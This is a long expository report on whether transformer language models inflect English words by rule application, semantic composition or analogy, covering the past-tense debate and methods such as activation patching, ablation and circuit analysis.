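# Inflection in transformer language models: rule application or semantic composition

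## What inflection is and what the two explanations claim

Inflection is the change of a word's form to mark a grammatical feature such as tense, number or person. English "walk" becomes "walked" in the past tense, "key" becomes "keys" in the plural, and in "the keys are on the table" the verb "are" agrees with its plural subject. The lemma is the dictionary form that stands for all the variants, so "go" is the lemma of "goes", "went" and "gone". Language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of a text, inflect common English words almost without error, although nobody gave them a grammar. Researchers disagree about how they do this. Under rule application, the model applies a single operation to every member of a grammatical category, regardless of the word's meaning or frequency. Under semantic composition, the model combines representations of meaning to produce the inflected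 form. An older alternative to both is storage and analogy, in which a system recalls forms individually and treats a new word like similar words it has encountered before.

### Regular and irregular forms

The regular English past tense ending is spelled "-ed" but has three pronunciations, depending on the verb's last sound. It includes a vowel after [t] or [d] ("patted", "padded"), and is pronounced [d] after other voiced sounds ("sagged") and [t] after other voiceless sounds ("sacked"). Irregular verbs depart from this pattern. "Go" and "went" share no sounds, "sing" and "sang" differ in a vowel, and "hit" does not change. Many irregular verbs belong to small groups, such as "cling", "fling" and "sling", that change in the same way.

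Irregular verbs are few but frequent. Of the 4,039 verbs that Kirov and Cotterell (2018) used for their experiments in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, 168 were irregular. Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, started from the same list and built a training set in which each verb appeared as often as it does in real text. Irregular forms then made up 31.3 per cent of the occurrences. A system could therefore do well on ordinary text either by memorising the common past tenses and adding "-ed" to the rest or by memorising nearly everything, and its accuracy would not show which it had done.

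Other English endings have exceptions too, though fewer. *On Language and Connectionism* (Pinker and Prince, 1988) lists a handful of odd plurals ("oxen", "children", "mice"), nouns that do not change ("sheep"), and nouns that change their last consonant ("leaf", "leaves"). For the third person singular, it lists little more than "is", "has", "does" and "says".

Unlike inflection, derivation makes a new word, often of another class, as when "teach" becomes "teacher" or "happy" becomes "unhappiness". Dictionaries usually give the new word its own entry. Inflection keeps the same lemma, and the grammar of the sentence requires it. For example, "yesterday she" needs a past-tense verb, but grammar never requires "teacher" rather than "instructor". Derivation can also affect inflection, because verbs made from nouns take the regular ending even when they sound like the irregular verbs "fly" and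 "ring". A baseball player "flied out" if someone caught the fly ball he hit, and an army "ringed" a city with artillery.

### Choosing the feature and producing the form

To inflect a word in running text, a model must first select the grammatical feature the word should carry, such as plural or past. This step is called feature assignment. The model must also produce the form that expresses that feature on a given lemma, such as "went" for "go" plus past, which is called realisation. Either step can fail without the other. "Yesterday she goed" correctly marks the verb as past but uses the wrong form, while "the keys is" uses a valid English verb form with the wrong number.

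Inflection requires a model to work out which form is needed and then produce it, and most experiments test one of these jobs much more than the other. In an agreement task, the model is given "the keys to the cabinet" and the experimenter compares its scores for "are" and "is". Both are among the most common words in English, so producing either is easy, and the difficulty is in identifying "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the subject. Past-tense tasks usually supply the feature. The network that Kirov and Cotterell trained on several inflections at once received the lemma and a tag for the form wanted, so it only had to produce "took" from "take" and the tag for past. A result about agreement is therefore weak evidence about how a model builds past tenses, and vice versa.

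Some tests require both choosing an inflection and building the inflected form. In the procedure that the psychologist Jean Berko introduced in 1958, a child hears that a man is "ricking" and completes the sentence "Yesterday he ...". The child must infer the tense from "yesterday" and build "ricked", which the child has never heard. Since "yesterday" makes the tense obvious, the test mainly measures whether the child can build the form.

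### The past-tense debate

The question whether a network needs rules for any of this is older than language models. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a network that learned past tenses with no rule written into it. It took the sound of the lemma as a pattern over 460 on-off units, each standing for a combination of phonetic features in three neighbouring sounds, and produced the past tense as a pattern over 460 more. Every input unit had a connection to every output unit, with no layer in between. Output unit i added up the active inputs, each multiplied by the weight of its connection:

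netᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼwᵢⱼ

and switched on with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(netᵢ − θᵢ)/T)), where θᵢ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the response is. During training a procedure compared the output with the correct past tense unit by unit. Where a unit was wrongly off, the procedure raised the weights from the active inputs slightly, and where it was wrongly on, it lowered them.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very frequent verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network at first got the irregular verbs right, then began to favour regularised forms such as "comed", then recovered, much as children do. Rumelhart and McClelland also tested it on 86 new verbs. For 48 of the 72 regular ones, the correct past tense was the only strong response. Six regular verbs, including "jump" and "pump", produced no strong response. The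 network correctly produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", but it also produced "slept" for "slip". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that behaviour can follow a rule without the mechanism containing that rule, just as a honeycomb has a regular structure that is not specified in any of its parts.

Pinker and Prince's long, mostly hostile reply criticized the model's coding of sounds, which could not distinguish certain words, and its training order, which they thought had artificially produced the childlike dip. Two of their other arguments are relevant to any network. The first is that the regular rule applies to a variable, "stem", whatever verb fills it, so it works even for a verb unlike any the learner has met. A network that links particular sounds to particular endings has no such variable, which would explain why the model produced no output for "jump". The second is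 that inflection depends on the identity of the word as well as its sound. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung", and a network given only sounds must produce the same past tense for both.

They also denied that a verb's meaning determines whether its past tense is regular or irregular. "Come", "go" and "get" keep their irregular pasts in every figurative use, and "understand" becomes "understood" although its meaning has nothing to do with standing. But they conceded that examining individual units will not settle whether a network replaces rules, implements them, or does something in between. The wiring diagram of a computer that proves theorems shows no rules either, even though the computer is running a program made of them.

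The dual-route view, which grew out of this reply, holds that a speaker first checks memory for an irregular form and uses it if there is one, and otherwise adds the regular ending by rule. Memory in this account is associative, which explains why people occasionally say "brang" as the past tense of "bring". In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), McClelland and Patterson set out what the view predicts and argued that the evidence went against it. If the rule depends only on whether a word is a verb stem, regular endings should be equally acceptable on all stems. But Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that people rate the regular past of an invented verb higher when the verb resembles a group of real verbs that are all regular, such as the 300 or more that end in a sound like the last one in "rush" or "laugh". Meaning also has some effect. When Michael Ramscar put the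 invented verb "frink" into contexts that suggested either drinking or blinking, people tended to say "frank" for the drinking sense and moved towards "frinked" for the blinking sense.

These findings are evidence against a single uniform rule, but weaker evidence against rules in general, because Albright and Hayes reproduced the graded ratings from their own study with a program made of explicit rules, some general and some very specific, each with a confidence score. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed twenty-five years of the debate and thought it unclear who had won.

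Kirov and Cotterell revisited the question with a recurrent encoder–decoder, a type of network originally built for translation, which here reads a verb sound by sound and produces its past tense. Among verbs it had not trained on, it got 98.9 per cent of the regular ones right and 28.6 per cent of the irregular ones, or five verbs. Three of the five were compounds of verbs from the training data, such as "retell", and a fourth was "sling", which resembles "cling" and "fling". The network seems to handle these irregular verbs by analogy, while also inflecting regular verbs almost perfectly. On the same data, Albright and Hayes's rule program got all the regular verbs right and none of the irregular ones.

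Kirov and Cotterell also reported that the network's probabilities for invented verbs tracked human answers somewhat better than the rule program did, with rank correlations of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same design repeatedly from different random starting points and found that this claim did not hold. The correlation for regular forms ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 across runs. The fit was still poor when they treated each trained network as one participant and pooled fifty of them, and the older rule program did better on six of eight measures. The network's accuracy on real verbs did replicate.

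Corkery and colleagues also examined their network's internal states. Verbs with similar endings had similar states, and the network's vectors for individual sounds fell into three groups that matched the three pronunciations of "-ed". The network had therefore learned the categories that the rule refers to, but these results don't settle whether it used them as a rule. Kirov and Cotterell had declined to say whether their own network contained one route or two, because they could not see into its computations. How people inflect verbs is also disputed. In *Hijacking limitations of working memory load to test for composition in language*, Ullman, Bulut and Walenski (2024) found that regular past tenses are harder to hold in working memory than irregular ones, and took this as evidence that speakers store "walk" and "-ed" as two pieces.

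### What a transformer computes

The transformer is the design behind current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector, so researchers call the running total the residual stream.

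Attention heads and feed-forward layers both add to the residual stream. An attention head assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the vector at the current position. A feed-forward layer uses only the vector at the position it is updating. Agreement can therefore depend on attention heads. After "the keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb from the residual stream at "cabinet", a singular noun, and only attention heads can bring the information that "keys" is plural to that position.

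At the end the model compares the final vector x with a vector u for every token in its vocabulary. The result for each token, u · x, is its logit, a raw score that the model then converts into a probability. Experimenters often report the logit difference, the score of the correct form minus that of the incorrect one. It has a simple reading:

logit(are) − logit(is) = (u_are − u_is) · x = ln [P(are) / P(is)]

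A difference of 2 makes "are" about seven times as probable as "is". Because every component adds its output to x, a researcher can calculate how far each head and each layer shifted the score towards "are", setting aside a rescaling step that transformers apply before the comparison.

### Why tokens complicate the question

Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, build their vocabularies from common character sequences, so tokens need not match stems and endings. "Walked" may be a single token, whose vector has no built-in relation to the vector for "walk". The model can then write "walked" by choosing that one token, without adding "-ed" to a stem. An invented verb such as "rick" may be split into several tokens, and "ricked" may be split differently, for instance into "r" and "icked". Before the model could apply a rule that adds an ending to a stem, it would have to combine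 such pieces into a single representation of the stem.

The most natural comparison, between familiar and invented words, can therefore mislead. If a model inflects "walk" perfectly but makes errors on "rick", it may have stored "walked" and have no general operation, or it may have a general operation that works poorly on words split into several tokens. Common irregular forms are also usually single tokens, so comparing "went" with an invented regular form mixes the effect of irregularity with that of token count.

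Tokenization also complicates measurement. If both candidate forms begin with the same token, the logit difference at that point is always zero, and the experimenter has to multiply probabilities over the whole sequence of tokens. Spelling also changes the task, because English writes all three pronunciations of the past ending as "-ed" but doubles some consonants ("patted") and drops some vowels ("hoping").

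None of this applied to the older networks, because their inputs were sounds. Ma and Gao also used sounds, training small transformers from scratch on phonemes. This keeps their study comparable with the earlier debate, but their models differ somewhat from language models trained on ordinary text.

### The hypotheses and what they predict

Experiments can test rule application only if it is defined narrowly. Kirov and Cotterell called any system rule-governed if it picks up systematic patterns, and pointed out that looking up an irregular form is the same as applying a rule that covers one word. No result could count against rules under that definition. Pinker and Prince's definition is testable. They treat a rule as a single operation that works the same way on frequent, rare and invented words, regardless of what the stem means or resembles. The operation may be spread over many weights.

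Semantic composition has two senses that the literature does not always distinguish. In the first, the model combines the meaning of a lemma with a feature, so "go" and past together produce "went". This is a claim about realisation. In the second, the model uses the meaning of the context to choose the feature. It infers from "last summer" that the verb should be in the past tense, or in British usage treats "the committee" as plural when the sentence is about its members. This is a claim about feature assignment, and it is compatible with a rule that then adds "-ed" regardless of meaning. When Ullman and colleagues test for composition, however, they mean the joining of a stem and an affix, which is much closer to what this report calls rule application.

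Earlier models had trouble with the sense of semantic composition that concerns lemmas. According to Kirov and Cotterell, several networks of the 1990s took meanings as input and produced sounds, but they gave each word its own arbitrary unit, so they had to memorise every form and could not handle new words. Language models largely avoid this problem because they give words with related meanings related vectors. However, those vectors also carry a word's identity, which is enough to inflect "ring" and "wring" differently. To support semantic composition, an experiment has to show that meaning affects inflection when identity stays fixed.

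The storage and analogy explanation predicts that how well a model handles a form will depend on the form's frequency and on similar forms. Ma and Gao made this more precise by distinguishing the number of different verbs that follow a pattern from how often each verb occurs. A learner with true categories should respond only to the number of verbs, while a learner that associates forms should respond to both. They expected transformers to fall in between, as rule learners with a noisy representation of the data, and such mixtures remain possible throughout.

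| Hypothesis | Invented words | Irregular verbs | Different languages | Removing a component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule application | Take the regular ending, whatever they mean or resemble | Need a separate store; without it the model writes "goed" | Each language has its own operation, uniform even where the default ending is rare | One set of components serves all regular forms; losing it spares "went" |
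| Semantic composition, lemma with feature | Come out better when the context gives the word a meaning | Go through the same computation as regular verbs | Past or plural has a similar representation across languages, though the forms differ | Losing the representation of "past" harms "walked" and "went" alike |
| Semantic composition, context decides the feature | Get the right tense or number even if the form is odd | Behave like regular verbs | Effects appear where a grammar lets meaning settle the feature | The model writes real words with the wrong tense or number |
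| Storage and analogy | Follow the most similar familiar words | Are secure when frequent and drift towards their neighbours when rare | Accuracy follows the frequency of forms in each language | Damage varies word by word, with no clean line between regular and irregular |

English alone is a poor test of the first column, because its regular past covers 86 per cent of the thousand most common verbs. A model that extends the default and a model that copies the most common pattern will both write "ricked". Dual-route theorists therefore looked for a language in which the default is rare and proposed the German plural in "-s". Only a small share of nouns take it, but they argued that speakers use it whenever memory fails. McClelland and Patterson answered with data from German speakers. Two members of the Mann family are "Manns", as the theory requires, but two girls called Ulrike can be "Ulriken",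 and usage is just as uneven across the other supposed default cases.

The last column also has a precedent in neurology. A patient whom Michael Ullman's group tested after brain damage could still produce 69 per cent of irregular past tenses, but only 20 per cent of regular ones and 5 per cent of those for invented verbs. This is very nearly the pattern a separate rule system predicts. McClelland and Patterson objected that the regular forms ended in two consonants on average and the irregular ones in 1.2, so a patient who had trouble pronouncing consonant clusters would show the same gap. A similar objection applies to experiments that disable part of a transformer or swap activations between two runs of it (activation patching), because the regular and irregular forms may differ in their number of tokens.

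## How interventions on a model locate a computation

An activation inside a transformer can correlate with number or tense without affecting what the model writes. To find out which activations do affect the output, researchers change one and measure how the output changes. Their main tool is activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of a model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for any task with two contrasting prompts, and agreement is an easy case.

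### One patch, step by step

The prompts "The keys" and "The key" form a minimal pair, because they differ only in number. A model should prefer "are" after "The keys" and "is" after "The key". The experimenter runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run the model reads "The keys". The experimenter stores its activations and notes the logit difference, logit(are) − logit(is).
2. In the corrupted run the model reads "The key", and the experimenter notes the logit difference again.
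3. In the patched run the model reads "The key" once more, but the experimenter overwrites the output of one component, such as a single feed-forward layer, with the value stored from the clean run. All later components compute as usual from the altered value.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the result so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it restored the clean score:

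recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run. Recovery is then (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The model favours "are" by about twenty to one in the clean run, "is" by about seven to one in the corrupted run, and "are" by nearly three to one in the patched run. The experimenter repeats this for every component to map recovery across the model. The values need not add up to 1, and a component that pushes towards the wrong form has a negative value.

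Copying the whole residual stream at the noun is uninformative in these two-word prompts. The noun is the last token and "The" is the same in both, so the patch is guaranteed to restore the clean run exactly at any layer. With "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", the experimenter can patch the noun and "cabinet" separately. If the patch at the noun works only in early layers and the patch at "cabinet" works only in later ones, attention heads in between have moved information about grammatical number from the noun to "cabinet". Researchers have traced English agreement this way.

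### Sufficient, necessary, or only different

The experimenter can patch in either direction. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can identify different components. Suppose a late component makes "are" more likely only if components A and B both signal a plural. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B still signals a singular, but noising either one breaks it. If a plural signal from either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it.

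A component can also be "sufficient" to restore an answer while relying on computation done by earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its stored activation already reflects what the head copied. Similarly, a late component could fully restore "are" while only passing on the grammatical number that earlier components had computed.

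Causal mediation analysis, the statistical method from which activation patching descends, gives these quantities names. Let Y(w, m) be the logit difference when the model reads the word w but one component has the value it would have for the word m. Then:

total effect = Y(keys, keys) − Y(key, key) = 3 − (−2) = 5

indirect effect = Y(key, keys) − Y(key, key) = 1 − (−2) = 3

direct effect = Y(keys, key) − Y(key, key)

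The recovery of 0.6 is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Measuring the direct effect requires the noising run, in which the model's input is "keys" but the component behaves as if it were "key". If that run gives +2 (also an invented number), the direct effect is 4. The direct effect of 4 and the indirect effect of 3 then add up to 7, more than the total of 5, because the component and the other routes through the model partly duplicate each other. The component looks important by the sufficiency test (0.6) but minor by the necessity test, because noising it removes only 1 of the 5 points.

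Other interventions differ in what they substitute and in how much of the model can see the change.

| Intervention | What replaces the activation | What a large effect is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | The clean value, in the corrupted run | The component is sufficient to restore the answer, together with the upstream work it has absorbed |
| Noising, a form of resample ablation | The corrupted value, in the clean run | The component is necessary, and carries something that differs between the prompts |
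| Causal tracing | The clean value, in a run with noise added to the input | The component is sufficient to restore something that the noise destroyed |
| Path patching | A value from the other run, visible to only one later component | The component affects that later component directly |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over many prompts | The answer depends on how the component departs from its average |
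| Zero ablation | Zeros | The output depends on the component, for whatever reason |

If patching head A changes the verb, A may act only through a later component B, or it may act on the verb directly while B reads A's output and strengthens the effect. Ordinary patching, which patches A for the whole model, gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by letting the patch reach only B or only the model's output.

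Zero ablation supports the weakest conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows this with a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so the model depended on them even though they carried no information specific to Paris or any other capital. A zero-ablation study of agreement could likewise mistake neurons that the model uses for every sentence for neurons that encode grammatical number.

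### The minimal pair decides what patching can find

Patching between two prompts locates only the computation that differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but not any that detect political leadership or establish that the answer is a country, since those do the same thing in both runs.

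An experiment that uses "The key" and "The keys" therefore locates only the components that process number. The model must also predict that a verb comes next, that it should be in the present tense, and that a form of "be" is likely. None of this differs between the prompts, so components that do only this work get a recovery near zero. To find where the model represents tense, the experimenter needs a pair such as "Every day she" and "Yesterday she". To find where it represents the lemma, the experimenter must change the verb and keep the tense fixed.

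Even within one task, the choice of word to change affects the result. Zhang and Nanda tested this on indirect object identification, in which a model given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to several groups of attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the correct name to the end. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they patched after changing the second "John", but found all three with almost every version of the method when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

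### Corruption and metrics

How the experimenter corrupts the input matters as much as the choice of word. Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a model recalls facts, adds random noise to the vectors of the tokens under study, usually with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. Applied to "keys", this noise would destroy information about the noun's identity as well as its grammatical number, and perhaps even the information that the word is a noun. A component that restores the prediction "are" might be restoring any of this information.

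Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. With noise, the effect of restoring feed-forward layers peaked clearly around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was much less distinct and two to five times lower. They suspected that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on real text, and found some support for this in the name movers. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Noise made them split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), whereas replacement kept the usual pattern and only swapped the names' roles. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers brought back the whole logit difference under replacement but only about half under noise.

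They recommend replacement where a suitable word with the same number of tokens exists, but they did not conclude that results obtained with noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. "Key" and "keys" usually have the same number of tokens. Invented words often will not, because they may split differently, and then the positions in the two runs don't line up. Restoring several neighbouring layers together can also inflate a peak. In GPT-2 XL, the joint effect at the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

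The choice of metric can also change the measured recovery. In the invented example, recovery was 0.6 in logit difference. If we use the probability of "are" rather than "is", the three runs give 0.95, 0.12 and 0.73, and recovery becomes 0.73. Recovery is 1 if we use accuracy, because the model now picks the right verb. Using probability also makes it harder to detect components that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the name task. After corruption, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it very little, and Zhang and Nanda's probability test missed one of the two.

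Both papers prefer the logit difference, but it too can be misleading when a patch simply damages the model. Such a patch can give "are" and "is" equal scores. The logit difference is then 0, and the formula gives (0 + 2) / 5 = 0.4, which looks like a substantial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two scores separately, since a component that carries number should raise the score of "are" as well as lower that of "is".

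### Backup components

Removing a component can activate others that are normally idle. Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated a name mover head, backup heads performed its function instead. Thomas McGrath and colleagues called this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that later components compensated for about 70 per cent of what was lost. In that case, ablation shows only about 30 per cent of the component's contribution.

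Heimersheim and Nanda reply that this much is usually still visible, and that denoising is the better test when either of two components is enough on its own. The problem remains serious for experiments that compare regular and irregular verbs. If a model had backup components for producing "-ed" but none for "went", ablation would hurt irregular forms more, even if the removed components had contributed equally to both.

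### Patching a direction instead of a component

A single layer carries many kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch only one direction in its activations, for example a supposed plural direction. If a and b are the layer's activations in the two runs and v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

b + (v·a − v·b)v

which changes b along v and leaves everything else alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a patch can succeed even if the model never uses that direction. Their simplest case is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units with values x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Only the third unit does any work. The first has no influence on the output, and the second is always 0.

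A patch can carry values from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of the two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the right answer for x = 5, but the patch produced it through the second unit, which is idle in every normal run.

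Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction until patching it has the intended effect. Patching a direction in the feed-forward part of layer 8 reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7 per cent. The reduction fell to 13.5 per cent when they removed the portion of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. Patching the entire layer slightly increased the difference in favour of the correct name. A direction in the residual stream after the same layer passed both checks, with corresponding reductions of 140.7, 127.5 and 123.6 per cent. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the other name has the higher logit on average.

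*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of distributed alignment search, shows that the check also rejects the third unit of the toy network, which does the copying. If the experimenter removes the portion of its direction that the output ignores, the patch gives 1.8 where it should give 5. Wu and colleagues consider the supposed illusions ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. They also point out that the disputed direction in layer 8 changed the model's choice in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer on its own, because several components usually contribute to the answer.

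The reply shows that the check cannot be used to define a false result. It is a weaker defence of the direction in layer 8, because patching the whole layer had no useful effect. The two groups also agree about the residual stream, where each found a direction that switched the answer in 70 to 75 per cent of cases. Researchers who find a plural direction inside a feed-forward layer therefore need to compare patching that direction with patching the whole layer before they conclude that the model uses it.

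### Locating and editing

Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that patching does not reliably show where to change a model's weights to alter a fact. Edits also worked in layers where causal tracing had found no sign of the fact. Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation. The edits add a simple matrix to a layer's output weights, W′ = W + abᵀ, which they showed is often nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction. Such an intervention can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, and it can do so in many layers, whether or not the fact is there. When they removed the part of the direction that does not itself affect the model's output, the effect almost vanished.

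Wu and colleagues objected to a related experiment in the same paper because each direction had been fitted to a single pair of facts and might not work for any other. Their objection has little bearing on the argument about weight edits. An edit that makes a model write "goed" would show that the edited layer can influence the past tense of "go", but it would be poor evidence that "went" had been stored there.

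### Whether a circuit is the only one

Researchers often use many patches to identify a circuit, a subset of components and connections claimed to carry out a task. Recent work casts doubt on whether a task has only one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for some very small networks, and found that several circuits could meet the usual criteria and that one circuit could support several interpretations. A companion paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), found that circuits identified in the same model from different samples of prompts can overlap little. The paper adds that some of this instability may be sampling noise, so it does not prove that a unique circuit is impossible to find.

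Yavuz found duplication inside small groups of neurons by asking three small models two-step questions, such as naming the villain in the film whose hero is Simba. Patching twelve neurons tended to make the models answer with the intermediate step. Testing all 4,096 subsets of each group showed that a few neurons were often enough to cause this. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer on 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another, and 7 of 8 in the third.

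In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different connections also compute differently. They had five models from the open Pythia family copy sequences of tokens, and used an automatic search to extract 75 circuits from prompts with rarer or more common tokens. Circuits for different frequencies shared 37 to 76 per cent of their connections on average, depending on the model. But connections found only in one frequency band's circuit helped with the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as with their own. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules, and a smaller study of subject–verb agreement found the same main pattern. Finding different circuits for inflecting common and rare verbs would therefore not by itself refute rule application, even though rule application predicts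 that frequency makes no difference.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from GPT-2 small and the name task. Of 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its connections, and a measure of functional agreement between circuits was close to zero. The behaviour was located mainly in early layers in about 48 per cent of the circuits and mainly in late layers in 44 per cent. Differences in size explain part of the low overlap, because a circuit of 10 connections can share at most 0.1 per cent with one of 10,000. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the behaviour was still located in different regions of the model in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits.

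This evidence covers one model and one task. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the inputs and kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method, including the definition of success. Together, the two studies suggest that the circuits one method finds may be interchangeable, and that different methods may find circuits that don't describe the same behaviour.

### What a located component leaves open

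Suppose a model is given "He likes to walk. Every day he", and patching one layer with its activation from "He likes to walk. Yesterday he" shifts the prediction from "walks" towards "walked", with a recovery of 0.6. The layer might supply a tense signal to a rule, combine the meaning of "walk" with the past, or retrieve a stored "walked". All three would give 0.6, because the experiment used one verb and the hypotheses make different predictions only for other verbs. A more complete circuit for "walk" would therefore not distinguish between them.

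A more informative experiment patches between prompts with different verbs. The experimenter takes the layer's activation from the "Yesterday" prompt with "walk" and inserts it into the model's run on "He likes to jump. Every day he". If the model writes "walked", the activation contained the form of a particular verb. If it writes "jumped", the activation carried the past tense separately from the verb. Even the second result would not rule out lookup, since a model could store "jumped" under the combination of "jump" and past.

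The experimenter therefore has to repeat the patch with invented verbs, which have no stored entry, and include some that resemble no real verb. If the model applies a rule, recovery should be about the same for invented verbs as for common verbs with the same number of tokens. If the model relies on stored forms and analogy, recovery should fall as the verbs become less familiar. To test for composition, the experimenter has to use the same invented verb in contexts that give it different meanings, as Ramscar did with "frink". If the layer's contribution to the inflected form changes with the meaning while the spelling and tense stay fixed, a rule that ignores meaning cannot explain the change.

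Comparing regular and irregular verbs provides a further check. If noising a component impairs the model's production of "walked" but not "went", this suggests that the component helps produce regular endings. If it impairs both, the result is ambiguous, because noising a component that only chooses the tense, before the model applies a rule or retrieves a stored form, would have the same effect.

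## Tests with invented and irregular words

The most direct way to look for a general operation is to supply a word that nobody has inflected before. Jean Berko did this with children in 1958, in what became known as the wug test, after a creature in one of the drawings. Shown one "wug" and then two, children said "wugs", a plural they could not have recalled because the word was new to them. *Words and Rules* makes the same argument from children's unprompted mistakes, such as "goed", "comed" and "holded", which they cannot have learned from their parents.

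A child who correctly inflects an invented word cannot be recalling that form, but has not necessarily applied a rule. "Wug" rhymes with "bug", "mug" and "rug", so the child could also form "wugs" by analogy with their plurals. Answers across many invented words give better evidence of which method the child used, because only analogy predicts that resemblance to real words will matter.

The test is weaker still for language models. Some of the words may not be new to them, because "wug", "blick" and "dax" are stock examples in psychology and linguistics and probably appear in web text. Even a word that is absent from the training text consists of tokens that occur in many other words, and the token "ed" occurs mostly at the end of past-tense forms. A model could therefore write "ed" after a fragment that "ed" often follows, without treating the whole word as a verb stem.

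Models produce new forms in ordinary text. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, compared text written by GPT-2 with the 7.7 billion words it was trained on. GPT-2 had coined words such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". This is good evidence that the model does not only reproduce stored forms, but it does not show whether the model uses a rule or analogy, because "Swissified" could come from adding "-ed" to a new verb or from imitating "classified" and "modified".

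### Where rules and analogy disagree

When every similar word takes the same ending, a rule and an analogy produce the same form. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, therefore studied the nouns that English speakers make from adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness", where the ending varies more. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" ("availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. These nouns are formed by derivation, so the study bears on inflection only indirectly.

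Hofmann and colleagues studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could train two much simpler programs on adjective–noun pairs from the same text and see which program's choices matched GPT-J's. One was Albright and Hayes's rule program, which researchers had also compared with the networks in the past-tense debate. The other, the Generalized Context Model, works by analogy.

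The study's preprint, which Hofmann and colleagues released in 2024 under the same title, explains how each program reaches a decision. The rule program extracts what pairs of words share, merges the results into increasingly abstract rules, and applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word. The analogy program makes no rules. It keeps every pair and adds up how similar the new adjective x is to all the adjectives w that take a given ending:

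support for "-ness" = Σ n(w) · similarity(x, w), over all w that take "-ness"

The program does the same for "-ity" and picks the ending with more support. One version counts every word once, so n(w) = 1. The other sets n(w) to the number of times the word occurs in the text. The rule program also came in these two versions.

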